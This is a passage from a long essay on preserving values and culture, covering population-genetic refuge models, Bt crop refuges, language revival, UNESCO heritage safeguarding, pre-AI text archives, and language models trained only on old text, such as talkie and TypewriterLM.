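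The standard model of migration imagines many populations of effective size $N$, each of which replaces a fraction $m$ of its members every generation with migrants from the rest. Drift pulls the populations apart and migration pulls them together, until

$$F_{ST} \approx \frac{1}{4Nm+1}.$$

$F_{ST}$ is 0 when all populations have the same mix of variants and 1 when each has only one variant. The product $Nm$ is the number of migrants per generation. One migrant gives an $F_{ST}$ of 0.2, and ten give 0.02. One migrant has the same effect on a population of 5,000 as on one of 50, because the migrant is a smaller part of the larger population, but that population also drifts more slowly.

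Whitlock and McCauley (1999), in *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration*, warn against applying this formula to real populations because it assumes that all populations are the same size, exchange migrants equally and have had time to reach a balance. They calculate that with one migrant per generation, a population of 50 gets halfway to that balance in about 14 generations, while a population of 5,000 takes nearly 1,400.

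Many conservationists have followed a rule of one migrant per generation. Kolodny, McLaren and colleagues (2019) object in *Reconsidering the management paradigm of fragmented populations* that the rule protects variety within each population at the expense of variety between populations. They add that many species became rare only in the last century, so their scattered populations still carry much of the old diversity, which hasty mixing could destroy.

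People in a living refuge also face literal inbreeding. An inherited form of dwarfism is unusually common among the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, and geneticists have traced it to a couple who arrived in 1744. A community can avoid this by welcoming converts, but converts bring their own ideas about how to live.

### Refuges that farmers plant

Farmers create refuges for certain crop pests. Bt crops contain genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which make the plants poisonous to those pests. A few insects carry a gene variant that lets them survive. To stop that variant from spreading, farmers plant some ordinary crops nearby, where insects without it can live and breed.

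The method works best when resistance is recessive, meaning that an insect needs two copies of the variant to survive on a Bt plant. Suppose the variant has frequency $q$, a share $r$ of the insects grow up on ordinary plants, and all the survivors mate at random. Everything survives in the refuge, but on the Bt crop only the fraction $q^2$ with two copies does. In one generation $q$ rises by

$$\Delta q = \frac{(1-r)\,q^2(1-q)}{r+(1-r)\,q^2} \;\approx\; \frac{1-r}{r}\,q^2 ,$$

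where the approximation holds while $q$ is small. Starting from $q = 0.001$, the variant takes this long to become the commoner one:

| Share of insects in the refuge | Generations |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 260 |
| 5% | about 60 |
| 1% | 15 |

A smooth-growth approximation gives about 250 generations for the largest refuge and 10 for the smallest. These estimates are too low because insects breed in separate generations. For a moth that breeds four times a year, the time is 65 years with the largest refuge and less than four with the smallest.

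The refuge slows resistance by supplying mates. At the start, only one insect in a million has two copies of the resistance variant, so with a 20% refuge there are about 250,000 insects from the ordinary plants for every survivor from the Bt crop. The survivor almost certainly mates with one of them, and their young have only one copy and die if they feed on Bt plants. If the refuge were too far away for the insects to meet, the survivors would mate with each other, and all their young would be resistant. The plants must also be poisonous enough to kill insects with one copy. If those insects survived, resistance would take over in about six generations, even with a 20% refuge.

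Field evidence broadly supports the theory. Bruce Tabashnik, Thierry Brévault and Yves Carrière (2013) reviewed 77 studies from five continents and found that resistance had made Bt crops less effective against some populations of 5 of 13 major pests. Resistance evolved more slowly where it was recessive and refuges were abundant. The pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton, stayed susceptible in Arizona, where farmers planted refuges, and became resistant in India, where few did. Arizona and India differ in many other ways, so a Chinese study by Peng Wan and colleagues (2017) is more convincing. They monitored pink bollworm at 17 sites for 11 years. Resistance was increasing until farmers widely adopted a cheaper hybrid seed, a quarter of which happened to grow into plants without the Bt toxin. Resistance then declined, as the researchers' model predicted.

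These refuges are useful because insects leave them. A wall around the ordinary cotton would protect the moths inside but do nothing about resistance outside. The trees of Italy and the Balkans, by contrast, became distinctive because the Alps and the sea kept them apart. A refuge for values could preserve an outlook by separating its members from everyone else, or it could make the wider society less uniform by sending people and arguments out, though doing more of one usually means doing less of the other.

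### When values do the travelling

Values can spread by persuasion, whereas moths can pass on their lack of resistance only by mating. British Quakers in the eighteenth century expelled members who married outside the faith, so they were nearly closed as a breeding population. Yet nine of the twelve founders of the 1787 committee against the slave trade were Quakers, and within a few years hundreds of thousands of people who had never attended a Quaker meeting had signed petitions against it.

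The migration formula counts individuals who move, but a television series or a chatbot can reach every home in a community without anyone moving in. An Amish farm an hour from Philadelphia may be more isolated from such influence than a Pacific island with a good internet connection. The calculation for ten refuges also assumed that they drift independently, but one source can reach many communities at once, so ten that rely on the same AI system might lose the same outlook together.

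The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier (2001) built a model of how minority values survive under this kind of pressure. Let $q$ now be the share of people who hold outlook $i$, while everyone else holds $j$. Parents who hold $i$ pass it on directly with probability $d_i$. If they fail, the child copies a random adult from the whole society, who holds $i$ with probability $q$. Parents who hold $j$ succeed with probability $d_j$, and their other children also copy a random adult. If families are equally large, the share changes according to

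$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)(d_i-d_j).$$

Each group loses children who copy an adult from the other group, and gains children from the other group in the same way. If parents in both groups succeed equally often, these losses and gains are equal and the minority's share stays the same. Otherwise the group whose parents succeed more often grows. The minority shrinks towards zero if $d_i$ is always lower than $d_j$, and eventually becomes the whole population if $d_i$ is always higher.

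Both outlooks can last if parents try harder as their group becomes rarer. Bisin and Verdier think this is common, since parents in a large majority can rely on society to teach their values. Suppose minority parents' effort is $d_i = 0.2(1-q)$ and majority parents' effort is $d_j = 0.8q$, where $q$ is the minority's share of the population. The two efforts are equal when $q$ is 20%. If $q$ falls to 5%, $d_i$ rises to 0.19 and $d_j$ falls to 0.04, so the minority recovers.

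But $d_i$ can also fall as the group gets smaller, because parents may need a school, a congregation and other families to pass on their outlook. In that case, the minority collapses below some size, however hard its members try. This seems the greater danger for values that people can only practise together, so a refuge may fail well before its last member dies.

Seclusion helps in a simple way. If a fraction $h$ of the adults whom minority children might copy come from their own community, and the rest from society at large, the equation still holds with $d_i$ replaced by

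$$d_i + (1-d_i)\,h .$$

If a community supplies half of children's role models outside the family, parents who succeed 30% of the time do as well as parents who succeed 65% of the time in an open society. A shared AI system could have the reverse effect. In the extreme case, every minority child who does not take after the parents copies a system that favours $j$, and nobody converts to $i$. With $d_i = 0.8$, the minority would keep a third of its share after five generations. The experiments on contested motions suggest that real chatbots move towards their users' views more than this assumes.

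Family size also matters. The Amish keep growing even though some of their children leave, because they have large families. The Shakers, an American sect that forbids sex, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful, because they can replace members only with converts.

The equation also leaves out adults who change their minds, and it measures only the share of people who hold an outlook, not whether the outlook itself changes. If the share of Quakers had stayed constant since 1700, $q$ would not have changed, even though early Quakers often owned slaves and later ones condemned slavery.

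### Communities that AI could seal

Living communities have so far been poor at keeping values unchanged, because children grow up and meet outsiders, and the old die. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that AI could remove these causes of change. He expects it to make the outside world more frightening, with media that hijack people's attention and manipulation tailored to each person. That would give parents who want to shield their children a good reason to do so.

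AI would also make seclusion easier. Religious parents now have to vet books, find teachers and watch what their children read, and the children may later struggle to find work outside the community. Shlegeris imagines AI systems that write thousands of engaging novels that fit a church's beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and monitor every message a child receives. If AI made everyone rich enough not to need a job, members would lose little by staying apart. If medicine stopped ageing, the same elders could run the church for a thousand years. In the equation, $d_i$ and $h$ would both approach 1.

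Shlegeris thinks most people would keep a faith central to who they are, even if that meant giving up the principle that they should believe whatever they would believe if they were wiser. If an AI told them that their faith was mistaken, he thinks they would switch to another AI. He says many of his friends disagree and expect people with better information to revise their beliefs.

His scenario sets aside the possibilities that AI takes over, that a few people seize power, and that governments decide how far AI may help people shut out other views. Many democracies already regulate home schooling, and they might not let parents monitor every message a teenager receives. Teenagers could also use AI to get around the filters, though a system that watched everything would make that hard.

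Isolation alone would not freeze a community's values. Isolated populations keep drifting, and churches with little outside contact have often split over matters outsiders could barely understand. But AI could reduce this kind of change too. If the same AI tutor taught every generation the same lessons and corrected every departure from them, the community's values would be something close to the fixed copy in a seed bank, though living people would still believe in them.

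This seriously challenges the view that values always change when people preserve them. Such a community might suit people who want a reserve for measurement or restoration. But it would be a bad place to grow up, because the freedom to reject one's upbringing means little to someone who cannot learn about alternatives.

A perfect filter might not preserve the value either. Shlegeris notes that churches today teach members to work at their faith, for instance by praying when they have doubts. These members know that other people live differently, and they stay anyway. After centuries behind a perfect filter, their descendants could recite the same creed and keep the same commandments without ever having a reason to doubt them, so they would no longer need the steadfastness their ancestors counted as a virtue.

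## Languages and crafts: lessons from cultural preservation

Apprentices can quit a craft, and pupils can speak another language after school. Efforts to preserve crafts, festivals and languages therefore give some evidence of how well preservation works among people who are free to lose interest. The people running these efforts have also been doing it long enough to change their minds about what they should preserve.

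### From documents to transmission

In 1989 UNESCO adopted a recommendation on "traditional culture and folklore", the first international legal text in the field. Smeets (2025), in *Definitions and Glossaries for UNESCO's 2003 Convention*, explains that "safeguarding" then mainly meant documenting and archiving traditions and protecting the interests of researchers. A folklorist could safeguard a song in this sense by recording it and storing the tape, much as a gene bank stores seed, even if nobody sang it again.

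Experts at a 1999 conference in Washington criticised this approach, and most also rejected the word "folklore". At a 2001 meeting in Turin, the anthropologist Lourdes Arizpe proposed that heritage consists of performances and processes. The definition agreed there began with "peoples' learned processes" and mentioned products only afterwards. The following year, a group of Dutch experts added that the people who carry on a tradition should be the ones to recognise it as their heritage.

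UNESCO's 2003 Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage defines safeguarding as "measures aimed at ensuring the viability of the intangible cultural heritage". These measures include documentation, research, transmission through teaching, and revitalisation. Transmission is the core because a practice can die even if all the other measures succeed. A researcher can film every movement a boatbuilder makes, but the craft will still end with him if he has no apprentice. Most crafts passed from one generation to the next for centuries without documentation.

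The convention considers only heritage that is compatible with human rights, so it excludes the cruel outlooks that a stored record could include. It also covers languages only as vehicles for other heritage. Smeets suspects that states unhappy with their own linguistic diversity pressed for this limit. A government-run reserve of values would probably face stronger pressure of the same kind, since a government may tolerate a minority's songs more readily than the minority's beliefs about who should rule.

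### A shrine rebuilt every twenty years

Ise Jingu, in central Japan, is the country's most revered Shinto shrine. About every twenty years, builders put up new copies of its 125 buildings and take down the old ones. The first recorded rebuilding was in 690. The Associated Press (2025) reports that the 63rd has begun and will end in 2033, taking about nine years and costing $390 million. Craftspeople will also remake more than 1,500 garments and ritual objects.

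A stone temple can stand for centuries after the last person who knew how to build it has died. The wood at Ise doesn't last that long, so people have to keep the building skills alive. Ise-Shima Tourism, the local tourist board, calls this "changing to remain unchanged" in *Shikinen Sengu, the largest ritual at Ise Jingu, conducted every 20 years*.

With rebuildings 20 years apart, a carpenter who works for 45 years can take part in at least two, learning at one and teaching at the next. If they were 50 years apart, hardly anyone would take part in two, and each crew would have to start without a colleague who had done the job before. Nobody knows why the founders chose 20 years. One theory, mentioned by the Associated Press, is that stored rice keeps for about that long. If that is right, the shrine's schedule, like a seed bank's, was based on how long something lasts in storage.

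The chain has broken at least once, during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when the regular rebuilding of the main sanctuaries stopped for more than a hundred years. The carpenters who resumed it had never met anyone who had worked on the previous rebuilding. They had documents and knew how to build other shrines, which was enough to start again, but architectural historians doubt that today's buildings match the earliest ones in every detail.

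The carpenters also need very large cypress trees. *Ise Jingu*, by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, says that the shrine began a 200-year planting programme about ninety years ago so that its own forests could eventually supply all the wood. In 2013 they supplied a quarter of it.

Ise has preserved techniques and ceremonies better than it has preserved their meaning. Before 1945 the Japanese state treated the shrine as the centre of an official cult of the emperor, and since then it has been a private religious body funded by donations. A carpenter in 1929 and another in 2013 could have cut the same joint for quite different reasons. Some ceremonies do require people to act on a value, though. When woodcutters fell a cypress for the shrine, they set the tip of one tree in the stump of another and bow to it together. Older men who seem to mean the gesture teach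 a new woodcutter both how to fell a tree and that he owes it thanks.

### When a practice goes on a list

Builders were working at the Ise shrine long before anyone called it heritage. Many other practices attract official attention only when they are already fading, and some scholars think the attention changes them. In *Intangible Heritage as Metacultural Production*, the folklorist Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett (2014) argues that declaring something heritage turns it into a new cultural product. For example, a dance that villagers used to do at harvest becomes an example of the village's heritage, and the dancers now have to think about officials and tourists. In an essay on UNESCO's early list of "masterpieces", Kirshenblatt-Gimblett adds that valuing and regulating a practice changes how its people relate to it.

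People can also come to treat the registered version of a practice as the correct one. *Open-access Safeguarding* proposes, as a hypothesis for scholars to test, that this version may acquire the prestige of high culture while everyday versions lose their standing. If an official file described how to make a festival soup, for instance, people might start to think that a grandmother who has always added carrots makes it incorrectly.

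Display could damage a value more than it would damage a dance, because it can change people's reasons. If a village famous for taking in strangers is put on a list, visitors will come in order to be taken in, and the hosts may begin to do it for the village's reputation or for money, like the paid French speakers on Appiah's imaginary island.

The usual reply is that unlisted practices also change or die. Listing seems to have made little difference to the storytellers of Jemaa el-Fna, the main square of Marrakech. Worry about the square's future helped inspire the masterpieces programme, and UNESCO proclaimed the square a masterpiece in 2001. The number of storytellers kept falling, but it would be unfair to blame the listing, because the decline had begun earlier as their audiences turned to television. To find out what listing does, researchers would need to compare practices that narrowly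 got onto a list with similar ones that narrowly missed.

Change is not always a loss. Experts who met in Nara in 2004 declared that "authenticity", as curators apply it to buildings and objects, is not relevant to intangible heritage, because communities constantly recreate it. On this view, a grandmother can add carrots to a traditional dish without harming the heritage, but giving an official the power to forbid the change would harm it.

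Kirshenblatt-Gimblett also argues that safeguarding is unnecessary for a practice that is truly alive and will not save one that is almost dead. This leaves out the practices in between, which have good teachers but too few pupils. A stipend for two apprentices might decide whether such a craft survives, and it need not involve a list or an audience.

### Three languages revived from texts

Language revival is the closest thing to a test of whether people can restore part of a culture from records. It has a clear sign of success that values lack, which is whether children grow up speaking the language. Three of the best-known cases are Hebrew; Wampanoag, an Algonquian language of Massachusetts; and Myaamia, a related language of the Miami people of Indiana and Oklahoma.

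| | Hebrew | Wampanoag | Myaamia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last native speakers before the revival | By the 2nd century AD | 19th century | Mid-20th century |
| Main records | Bible, rabbinic texts, prayers, poetry | Bible of 1663, wills, deeds, letters | Jesuit dictionaries from about 1700, linguists' notes from about 1900 |
| Leaders of the revival | Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, schoolteachers and settlers, from the 1880s | Jessie Little Doe Baird and Wampanoag communities, from 1993 | Daryl Baldwin, the linguist David Costa and the Miami tribe, from the 1990s |
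| Speakers now | Millions | A few children raised in it, some proficient adults, hundreds of learners | A few families and teachers, hundreds of learners |

Hebrew had a large advantage over the others because Jews kept praying, studying and writing in it, and travellers sometimes used it when they had no other language in common. Zuckermann (2009), in *Hybridity versus Revivability*, calls the language "comatose" in this period because it was nobody's mother tongue. But Ben-Yehuda's first supporters could read it, and many could write it, so they were adding speech to skills they already had.

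The Wampanoag had no native speakers left to learn from. Baird studied linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work out the grammar from old documents, many of them land deeds and wills written by Wampanoag people. Nobody had recorded the sound of the language, so she and her colleagues inferred it from the spelling and from related languages that people still speak. They filled gaps in the vocabulary the same way. Her youngest daughter became the first native speaker in several generations. Costa reconstructed Myaamia by similar methods, and Baldwin and his wife raised their children with it at home.

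None of these languages came back as it was. The Hebrew revivalists wanted to speak the Hebrew of the Bible, with its Semitic grammar and pronunciation, but nearly all of them had grown up speaking Yiddish. Zuckermann argues that they produced a hybrid, which he calls "Israeli". Most of its word forms are Hebrew, but many of its patterns are European. Biblical Hebrew had emphatic consonants, made further back in the mouth or throat, which most Israelis replace with a plain *k*, *t* or *ts*. Numbers in Biblical Hebrew also took the opposite gender from their nouns, a rule Israelis have largely dropped in everyday speech.

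He explains the result by two principles. The *founder principle* is that the people who start a language shape it far more than those who join later, so a few hundred Russian speakers at the beginning influenced Israeli more than the million who arrived at the end of the twentieth century. The *congruence principle* is that a feature is more likely to survive if several of the contributing languages share it, so the revivalists tended to keep the parts of Hebrew that resembled what they already spoke.

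Linguists disagree about whether Israelis speak revived Hebrew. The traditional view is that they do, but some scholars argue that they speak Yiddish with Hebrew words. The dispute is partly about where to draw the line between one language and another, which data cannot settle. Zuckermann and Holzman (2014), in *Let my people know!*, point to a practical consequence. They say that most Israeli pupils fail to understand the Hebrew Bible, and blame schools for treating its language as the pupils' own. That may be right, though pupils also have other reasons for struggling with the text. A trial that gave some classes a translation into modern speech would help to separate the explanations.

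Zuckermann admits he cannot prove that every revived language must be a hybrid, but he argues that if the Hebrew revivalists, with their exceptional zeal and records, could not revive a language unchanged, others are unlikely to. The Miami linguist Wesley Leonard takes a more positive view of change in his own people's language, Myaamia. He argues that the English influence on learners' Myaamia makes it a modern form of the language, and that nobody should judge it by how closely it matches their ancestors' speech.

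The congruence principle seems to apply to values too. People who take up Stoicism today mostly keep its advice on anger and worry, which fits modern psychotherapy, and drop its belief that a divine reason orders everything for the best. A reserve could limit this selectiveness by recording which parts of an outlook its holders thought essential, but it could not make later readers agree.

A language can also return without the outlook of the people who used to speak it. In the book of Ezekiel, the Hebrew word *hashmal* refers to the glowing substance in a vision of God, and in Israel today it means electricity. *Bitahon*, which religious writers used for trust in God, is now the ordinary word for security, as in the Ministry of Defence. In 1926 Gershom Scholem, a scholar of Jewish mysticism, worried that the old religious force was still in the words and would one day break out among people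 who believed they had made the language secular. Either way, the revival of Hebrew shows that people can restore a language in which values were once expressed, but it is much weaker evidence that they can restore the values.

### Documents where speakers are under pressure

Good records will not help a language whose speakers have strong reasons to give it up. About 8,000 people in four villages on the Tibetan Plateau speak Manegacha. In *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI*, the political scientist Gerald Roche uses their case to argue that AI will make hardly any difference to most threatened languages. The Chinese state provides no schools, books, road signs or medical translation in Manegacha. Its speakers face discrimination for being Tibetan, and other Tibetans discriminate against them as a linguistic minority. They cannot campaign for better treatment because the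 state tightly restricts campaigning.

Technology companies have presented their translation systems as a way to save languages. Roche notes that Google added 110 languages to its service at once, including Tibetan. A good Tibetan translation system might even harm Manegacha, since it would make Tibetan more useful, and Manegacha speakers are under pressure to adopt that larger language.

His point that the state will not pay for the expensive, labour-intensive work of building AI for such languages is likely to matter less over time, because the work is getting cheaper and speakers or sympathetic outsiders may be able to do it without the state. He also doesn't describe any village that tried such a tool and found it useless. His case is strong, though, on why people switch languages, which is what it rests on. If a mother speaks Mandarin to her son so that he will do well at school, a dictionary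 of Manegacha doesn't change her reason. In Bisin and Verdier's model of how parents pass on minority values, a better record leaves $d_i$, the chance that parents succeed, about the same.

The same would be true of an outlook whose holders lose jobs or face contempt because of it. An archive of their beliefs, however complete, might even become an excuse for doing nothing about that pressure.

### Seeds kept with their growers

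A gene bank can store a crop variety after everyone has forgotten how to grow it or what it was good for. In *Cultural Memory and Biodiversity*, Nazarea (1998) proposed "memory banking", in which researchers record farmers' knowledge of each variety alongside the seeds or cuttings. She developed the method among sweet potato growers in Bukidnon, in the southern Philippines.

Cultural Survival's *Fields of Memories as Everyday Resistance* describes how researchers collected life histories and showed farmers three varieties at a time, asking them to tell the varieties apart and explain their choices. The answers had little to do with yield. One woman grew bland potatoes to eat with dried fish, wet and sweet ones to have with coffee, and sweet, powdery ones for the children. She kept several varieties because no single one was best for all three uses.

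The project compared a remote village with one that sold more of its crop. Farmers in the commercial village grew fewer varieties, and the gap in how many varieties people knew of was even larger. Nazarea infers that knowledge disappears faster than the plants do. A comparison of two villages can't establish this, since they may have differed from the start, but we would expect this result if farmers stop talking about a plant before they stop growing it.

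After people began discussing the varieties they had lost, two other villages set up their own living collections. In Dalwangan, the chieftains and elders took charge of a plot of almost 4,000 square metres. One chieftain's extended family soon controlled it, and other villagers drifted away. When a long drought killed most of the plants, a woman rescued a third of the varieties and replanted them in her garden, and her neighbours took cuttings. In Maambong, a group of older women shared a plot about a fifth of the size, which one of them had donated so that people would remember her. They planted it in a day and swapped whatever they found until nearly everyone had nearly every variety. This gave them an unplanned backup, and the collection grew.

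Memory banking can also be a way of teaching. *Conserving biodiversity through use* describes a version in Ecuador in which young people collected the plants and interviewed their elders about them. When a grandchild does the interviews instead of a visiting researcher, the village gets both a document and someone who has heard the answers, can ask further questions, and may plant the seeds.

Communities do not always keep the crop varieties that are returned to them. The International Potato Center in Peru has given traditional native potatoes from its gene bank back to Andean farmers for free. *Dynamic guardianship of potato landraces by Andean communities and the genebank* found that 56% of households had abandoned the returned potatoes by the fourth year. The estimated chance that a household still grew them was 36% in year five and 18% in year fifteen, which works out at losses of about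 19% a year over the first five years and 7% a year over the next ten. Perhaps the farmers who cared least gave up first, or perhaps families found the potatoes harder to give up once they were used to them. Households kept the potatoes longer when a woman or someone over 60 managed the plot, and most farmers who kept them cited nutrition or culture.

In *Bio-cultural refugia*, Barthel, Crumley and Svedin (2013) use the title term for places that shelter species and also preserve practical knowledge of how to manage them. The knowledge may lie in seeds, tools and terraces, in written accounts, or in rituals, stories and shared rules. Like ice-age refugia, these places can resupply the surrounding area after a disaster.

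Barthel and colleagues take their examples from times of hunger. The number of food gardens in Britain rose from 600,000 to 1.5 million during the First World War, fell afterwards, and rose sharply again in the Second. When the Soviet Union collapsed and Cuba's imports dried up, the average Cuban's daily intake dropped from 2,900 calories to 1,800, and city dwellers used surviving farming knowledge to build a system of urban farms. In the 1990s, many Romanian workers went back to family plots in the countryside. Romania had collectivised most of its farms, and private farming survived mainly in the hills. Barthel and colleagues partly explain the workers' return by saying that Romania never collectivised its farms, but the actual history arguably suits their theory better.

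The two British booms were about twenty years apart, roughly the same interval as between rebuildings at Ise. Many people who had grown cabbages in 1918 were still there in 1939 to show their children how. If the second war had come in 1990, the novices would have depended much more on books.

IPBES, the international body that assesses biodiversity for governments, has since widened the definition. Its *Biocultural refugia* says these places also contain a diversity of "value and belief systems". That may well be true, but the wartime cases do not test it. Hungry people did not need persuading that food was worth growing, and they could learn to dig a vegetable bed without adopting their teacher's outlook.

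### Why some revivals worked

Records alone do not explain which of these efforts succeeded. Scholars can read Sumerian from thousands of clay tablets, but no parents raise their children in it. Irish is a stronger example because it never lost its native speakers, and the Irish state has supported it for a century and taught it in nearly every school. In the 2022 census, almost 1.9 million people said they could speak Irish, but only about 72,000 said they spoke it every day outside school. When state support began, English was already the language of work and of most homes.

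One common explanation of Hebrew's success is that it met a need that Irish did not. Jews arrived in Palestine speaking Yiddish, Arabic, Ladino and Russian, and Hebrew was the language they had in common. But a census from 1916 to 1918, which Zuckermann cites, does not fit this neatly. Ashkenazi Jews, most of whom could already talk to one another in Yiddish, took up the new language more than Sephardic Jews did:

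| Share who spoke it, 1916–18 | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Ashkenazi | 61.9% | 28.5% |
| Yemenite | 53.1% | 37.6% |
| Sephardic | 18.3% | 8.4% |

Conviction probably mattered at least as much as convenience, since most of the revivalists were Ashkenazi. In all three groups, more children than adults spoke the language. Schools help explain this, and they also brought together young people who later married and spoke the language to their own children. Irish schools have taught far more pupils, but most went home to English-speaking families.

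In the stronger cases, a group of people wanted what was being preserved for their own reasons and regularly used it together. This was true of the women of Maambong but not of the chieftains' plot in Dalwangan, although both had land, plants and outside help. Manegacha speakers may want to keep their language, but others control the schools and offices where they would need to use it. The Wampanoag and the Miami have committed people and their own programmes, but English is the main language around them, and it is too early to say whether their grandchildren will speak the languages at home.

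This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and people tend to write about the revivals that worked. Nobody has a full list of the failed attempts, so it is impossible to say how often groups with the same advantages fail. The evidence that living teachers help is firmer because it has an obvious explanation. A teacher, unlike a document, can correct a learner's mistakes.

Since the early 1990s, language activists in California have run a programme that pairs elderly speakers of Native American languages with younger learners. Each pair spends hundreds of hours cooking, driving and doing chores together without using English. A reserve of values could use the same method when only a few old people still live by a vanishing outlook. It should also record them, but while filming can take a week, a learner may need years to find out what such a person would do in a situation that neither of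 them expected.

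## Text archives and language models trained on the past

When nobody is left to teach an outlook, people can learn it only from records, most of which are texts. Libraries and websites hold far more text than anyone could read. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some people have tried to keep older text separate from newer text, because AI now writes much of what appears online.

### Text from before generative AI

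In March 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming set up a website called Low-background Steel, which lists collections of text, pictures and software from before generative AI became common. The name comes from steel made before the first nuclear tests. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after 1945 traces of radioactive fallout in the air ended up in the metal. Scientists who needed to measure very faint radiation therefore looked for older steel. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (Pant, 2025) describes a shielded room in Richland, Washington, that contains steel from the hull of the battleship USS Indiana.

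The listed collections include a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg, and a snapshot of open-source software that GitHub stored in a disused coal mine on Spitsbergen, the same island as the seed vault. Another is wordfreq, a database of how often people use each word in dozens of languages. Its maintainer, Robyn Speer, stopped updating it in 2024 because there was so much AI text online that she could no longer tell how people were writing.

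The comparison with steel is imperfect. Collectors of text go by date because no tool reliably detects AI writing the way a Geiger counter detects fallout. Pant points out that the Associated Press was already publishing automated reports on company earnings in 2015, and that a writer in 2025 may not have used AI at all. Fallout has also faded enough since countries stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere that new steel serves most purposes, but AI's influence on writing may not fade in the same way. Someone who writes an essay on marriage unaided in 2026 may have discussed the subject with a chatbot the year before, and for a reserve of values that influence matters more than who typed the words.

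Old text may also help keep AI systems varied. If developers train each model on the output of the previous one, uncommon material tends to disappear, because each model produces less of it than it was trained on. Pant describes two sets of experiments on this. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that a small model got worse over successive rounds of training even when they kept a tenth of the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the original data and added each round's output to it, which avoided the decline. Keeping old text therefore seems to help, although these experiments measured how well models predicted text and did not test which moral outlooks they could express.

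Archivists also need permission to copy new text. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine holds more than a trillion web pages, but EFF, a digital-rights group, reports that The New York Times has begun to block it. If other publishers do the same, historians may have a good record of the years before AI but not of the years in which it spread, and they would need both to measure what changed.

Even a complete archive contains no answer to a question its authors never considered. Someone who wants to know what an Edwardian vicar would have thought of test-tube babies has to read widely and then guess. A vintage language model produces such guesses automatically.

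### Building a vintage model

A language model assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, until the actual next token tends to get a high probability. Developers train vintage models in the same way, but only on old text.

The best-known example is talkie, the model that answered questions in the experiment on moral decline mentioned at the start. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The training data stops at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to then. The developers kept mainly to English because checking the data requires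 someone who knows the documents well.

Catalogue dates are not enough to keep later text out, because some are wrong and an old novel may come with a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues therefore wrote a program that looks for short sequences of words that do not belong to the period, and they removed the documents it flagged.

All the text came from paper, so software had to turn images of pages into letters, and it made many mistakes. In one transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City becomes the "Emerald Cit4". With the same amount of computing, a model trained on raw transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI-based software reads old pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserted modern facts.

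At this stage talkie could only continue a text. To make it a conversation partner, its developers first trained it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. Next, talkie answered a range of new requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a current AI model from Anthropic, judged the answers. Further training made the answers Claude judged better more likely. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the developers trained talkie on selected conversations between it and another current model, Claude Opus 4.6.

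### Where the present gets in

Later knowledge still got through, a problem called temporal leakage. An early version of talkie, when asked who was president in 1936, named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The released version can also give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two similar leaks in their model, TypewriterLM, to misdated journal volumes. The model had produced correct statements about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Libraries often catalogue a journal under the year it began, so later volumes of journals founded before 1913 had passed the date filter.

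One way to look for leaks is to measure how improbable a model finds a description of an event. If the description is $B$ bytes long, which in English is about one byte per letter, its surprise in bits per byte is

$$-\frac{1}{B}\log_2 P(\text{description}).$$

For a 100-letter description, a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte means that the model gives it a probability about a million times lower ($2^{20}$). Levine and colleagues tested talkie on descriptions of nearly 5,000 events and found that bits per byte increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found similar increases for several vintage models but none for a modern one.

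They also asked the models to explain and date 1,744 events. They did not test Ranke-4B, a family of models made by economic historians, but the table lists it alongside talkie and TypewriterLM.

| | talkie | TypewriterLM | Ranke-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.24 billion | 4 billion |
| Training text | 260 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens | 80 billion tokens |
| Text ends in | 1930 | 1913 | Various years, 1913 to 1946 |
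| Explained and dated earlier events | 34.5% | 6.2% | – |
| Explained later events, dated or not | 0.9% | 0.6% | – |

The low figures for later events are reassuring, but a model that can explain few events from any period would score low even if later text had leaked into its training data. Ranke-4B has the advantage that its versions stop at different dates, so researchers can compare them to see how a few more years of text change the model.

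Leaked values are much harder to find than leaked facts. A mention of the United Nations clearly shows that a vintage model has learned from text written after its 1913 cutoff, but answers that are slightly too tolerant of divorce for 1913 may simply resemble the views of the more liberal writers of the time. Luo and colleagues warn that their tests may have missed social values from after 1913, because finding them means drawing out particular answers and judging each one.

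Training with Claude is an obvious way for modern values to enter talkie. After this training, an early version of talkie wrote in numbered lists, a habit of modern chatbots, and Levine and colleagues accept that using an AI judge inevitably makes the model less true to its period. If the training changed the format of talkie's answers, it may also have changed the views talkie expresses on servants or marriage. Researchers could check this by putting the same moral questions to talkie and to the version from before the training with Claude.

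Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of this stage too. They trained TypewriterLM to converse using answers that contained only words from a particular old document, apart from common ones such as "the". This removes modern vocabulary, but old words can still express modern opinions, and an AI judge chose which examples to keep.

### What talking to talkie changed

In their experiment on the belief in moral decline, Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 121 British and American participants to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5, a modern model from OpenAI. They preregistered their main measure and sample size.

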